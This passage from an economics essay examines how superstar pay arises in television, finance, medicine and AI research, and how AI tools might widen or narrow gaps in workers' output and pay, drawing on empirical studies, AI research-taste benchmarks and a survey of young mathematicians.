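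Koenig could check whether stations had opened in places where top pay was about to rise anyway, because in 1948 the regulator found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top entertainers' pay did not rise in the areas that had been next in line for a station. In the areas that did get a station, top pay for doctors, engineers and managers did not rise either.

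The local effect also disappeared after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956 and filming moved to national centres. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show in Los Angeles, failed to become a national star and reportedly went back to giving piano lessons and playing live.

The gains from television went mostly to people who were already successful. About 60 per cent of the stars of 1950 had been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, before they appeared on television. Television gave them much larger audiences, though their abilities had probably changed little.

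Audience size affected entertainers' pay less than firm size is usually estimated to affect CEOs' pay. Autor reproduces results from an earlier draft in which a 1 per cent larger audience for an area's biggest show raised pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers by about 0.15 to 0.17 per cent. At that rate, an audience ten times as large raises pay by 41 to 47 per cent, while a firm ten times as large pays its CEO about 115 per cent more if the size elasticity of pay is one third. The comparison is rough because the entertainer at the 99th percentile may not have appeared in the biggest show.

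### Talent and rents in finance

A trader can apply a good decision to $1 billion with little more work than to $1 million. Kaplan and Rauh estimate that capital per employee at the top American securities firms rose from $124,000 in 1972 to almost $1.8 million in 2004. If talent explains high pay in finance, pay should rise more steeply with talent there than in other industries.

Célérier and Vallée (2015), in *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, tested this with surveys of French engineers between 1983 and 2011. French engineering schools choose students by their rank in a national exam, so the researchers could sort schools into ten groups by selectivity. Graduates of a school one group higher earned 6.5 per cent more in finance, but only 2 per cent more elsewhere. At those rates, graduates of the top group earned roughly 75 per cent more than graduates of the bottom group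 in finance, and 20 per cent more in other industries.

On average, engineers in finance earned 25 per cent more than other engineers. When the estimate allowed the reward for talent to differ between industries, the gap fell to 2.4 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The reward for talent in finance had nearly tripled since the 1980s.

Better contacts seem unlikely to explain the reward for school rank, because it was even higher outside France, where French school networks are probably weaker. Strong students also tend to finish younger, and comparing people from the same school by age at graduation gave similar results. The published version, Célérier and Vallée (2019), adds that talented people in finance work on larger projects and that project size raises pay more there than in other industries, as the assignment model predicts.

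However, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found no sign that finance was attracting more talented people in Sweden. They used Swedish administrative data that include measures of cognitive and other abilities. Neither talent nor the reward for it could explain the growing pay gap between finance and other industries, and they concluded that finance workers were capturing rising rents.

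The two countries may differ, or the French exam may measure abilities that the Swedish measures miss. But the French study has no data on what anyone produced. If banks share excess profits with their staff and give the largest shares to graduates of famous schools, pay would rise steeply with school rank even if those graduates were no more productive. CEO pay presents the same problem, because it rises with firm size under both competition and rent extraction.

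### Doctors and other people who serve top earners

Richer patients will pay more for the same improvement in quality, so the best surgeons' fees can rise with patients' incomes even though surgery seems to fail the condition about reach, since a surgeon can operate on only so many people. *The Spillover Effects of Top Income Inequality* (Gottlieb, Hémous and colleagues, 2025) builds an assignment model in which patients' incomes have the role that firm size has for CEOs. Each patient needs one doctor, each doctor can treat a fixed number of patients, and the best doctors treat the richest patients. When top incomes pull further ahead of the rest, so do the best doctors' fees, even though those doctors treat no more patients.

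The researchers tested this in 50 American labour markets between 1980 and 2012. Because local conditions could raise inequality among doctors and everyone else at the same time, they predicted each area's inequality from its mix of occupations in 1980 and national trends in those occupations. When top-income inequality in an area rose by one standard deviation, inequality among doctors rose by 1.1 standard deviations, and inequality among dentists and estate agents rose by 1.5.

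They found no such effect for engineers or managers, who mostly work for firms instead of selling personal services to local people. The result for managers fits the assignment model, in which the spread of pay depends on the spread of firm sizes, not on local incomes.

Some results fit less well. Among the 30 occupations most common in the top tenth of earners, the effect also appeared for airline pilots, computer systems analysts and office supervisors. Gottlieb and colleagues attribute these results to chance, since so many tests are likely to produce a few false positives. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the office supervisors' result, which is statistically the strongest of all 30.

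Because of these spillovers, AI could affect doctors' pay even if it treated no patients. If AI managers cut CEOs' pay, CEOs would pay less for the best surgeons. If the savings went to a few large shareholders, those shareholders might pay more. By the researchers' estimate, spillovers to doctors alone enlarge an initial rise in top-income inequality by 16 per cent.

### Nine-figure offers to AI researchers

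AI researchers have received offers well above what most CEOs earn. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that might have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate.

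Deitke's offer comes to $62.5 million a year, about 3.5 times the median pay of an S&P 500 CEO in 2025. Meta expected to invest about $70 billion that year, much of it in computing for AI. Suppose a tenth of that, $7 billion, went on computing for experiments and training new models. The offer would be worth making if Deitke raised the value of that computing by 0.9 per cent more than the next-best candidate would.

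A laboratory with a large training budget can justify a very large offer to a researcher, just as a large firm can justify high CEO pay. If Gabaix and Landier's exponents also applied to researchers, a laboratory with eight times another's budget would pay its best researcher twice as much, and an eightfold increase in every laboratory's budget would raise researchers' pay eightfold.

Nobody has published the data needed to test this. Companies do not have to disclose what they pay researchers, and the offers that newspapers report are probably the most extreme.

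The market for researchers also differs from the market for CEOs in that a laboratory can hire dozens of leading researchers, rather than filling a single top post. The closest equivalent to a CEO's post may be control over a large share of the computing power, which only a few people can have at once. Part of an offer may also pay for knowledge of a rival's methods, which, unlike talent, becomes less scarce once the researcher has shared it with a new employer.

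### What AI can copy of a researcher's skill

AI gives good researchers more reach by running more of their experiments, but it may also make their skill less scarce. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill they call experimental research taste. On eight AI research tasks, each model or human expert decided what to try, and the same AI coding agent ran the experiments, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill.

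The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same results, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including computing, and one by an expert cost $9,123.

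A laboratory would not pay a person much for a skill that it could rent so cheaply. Copying an AI that has the skill removes the extra pay that comes from scarcity, as it does for CEOs. But the experts in the test may not have been comparable to the few people who receive nine-figure offers. An AI that only matched a good researcher would leave the very best with an advantage.

The tasks were also easier to judge than much real research, because the models had access to the score for each attempt. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two older models, and their efficiency fell by half or more. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance.

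None of the 540 AI solutions examined contained a wholly new idea, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. The test therefore cannot show whether AI can match the rare researcher who invents a new method.

It also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published in the same fields. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions people pursued, but much worse at turning them into the specific approaches people chose. Using up to 17 times as many agents did not close the gap, so in this test more weaker researchers did not substitute for better ones. The comparison favours people, because an excellent idea that no human pursued would not count as a match.

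If choosing problems remains a human skill, AI could make it more valuable, because a bad choice wastes far more work when a researcher directs a thousand AI agents instead of ten assistants.

### When mathematicians' results stop being scarce

AI has gone further in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

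Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026 (*Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, 2026). Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

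The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the answers came before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI solutions to open problems, and opinions may have changed since. One respondent feared that universities would buy AI computing instead of funding postdoctoral researchers, at a twentieth of the price. Another thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

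The survey covered careers, not pay, and mathematicians had little superstar pay to lose. A proof can be useful to everyone in the field, and many weaker mathematicians together may never find it. But a university can't charge for the use of a theorem, so it has no reason to bid tens of millions of dollars for someone who might prove the next one. The three conditions can make a skill extremely valuable, but high pay also requires several employers who can profit from it.

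AI can also make talent harder to recognise. If published results are no longer evidence of ability, a university cannot tell the best candidate from the tenth best by reading their papers. Etingof and Gerovitch propose relying more on talks, discussions and oral exams. Where employers compete for talent, pay depends on the differences they can see, so pay gaps could shrink even if the real differences in ability stayed the same.

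### Gaps in output and gaps in pay

Studies disagree about whether AI tools narrow the performance gap between ordinary and outstanding workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less skilled agents improved most, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

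In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found the opposite among small-business owners in Kenya. With an AI adviser, owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The weaker group had asked for help with harder problems.

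The type of task can explain the difference. Customers often ask similar questions, and the support tool had learned from conversations in which good agents answered them well, so it passed their skill on to weaker agents. A business owner has to decide what to ask and whether the advice suits the business. The AI left those decisions to the owners, who differed in how well they made them. In general, AI should narrow the gap in performance when it takes over the step at which people differ most, and widen it when it makes that step more important.

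A task can move from one group to the other as AI improves. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A study from 2024 or 2025 may therefore describe a division of work that no longer exists.

A smaller gap in performance between employees does not always mean a smaller gap in their pay. Suppose one fund manager's expected annual return is 0.2 percentage points higher than another's, and each can manage $1 billion. The better manager is worth $2 million more a year. If AI halves the difference in returns but lets each manage $3 billion, the better manager is worth $3 million more. In customer support, where two slower agents can replace one fast agent, a smaller gap in performance should lead more directly to a smaller gap in pay.

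Pay can also rise less than output. Suppose an engineer uses an employer's AI system to produce $1 million more a year than a colleague, but could produce only $300,000 more at another firm, which lacks the system and its data. A rival would offer at most $300,000 extra, and the engineer and employer would bargain over the remaining $700,000. An engineer who could take the same tools to a new job would have a much stronger bargaining position.

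The business owners in Kenya keep their own profits, so when their results differ, their incomes do too. The support agents are employees, and their higher output per hour does not show what they could earn elsewhere. To find out how AI changes employees' pay, researchers would need to compare the offers workers receive from other employers before and after they start using AI.
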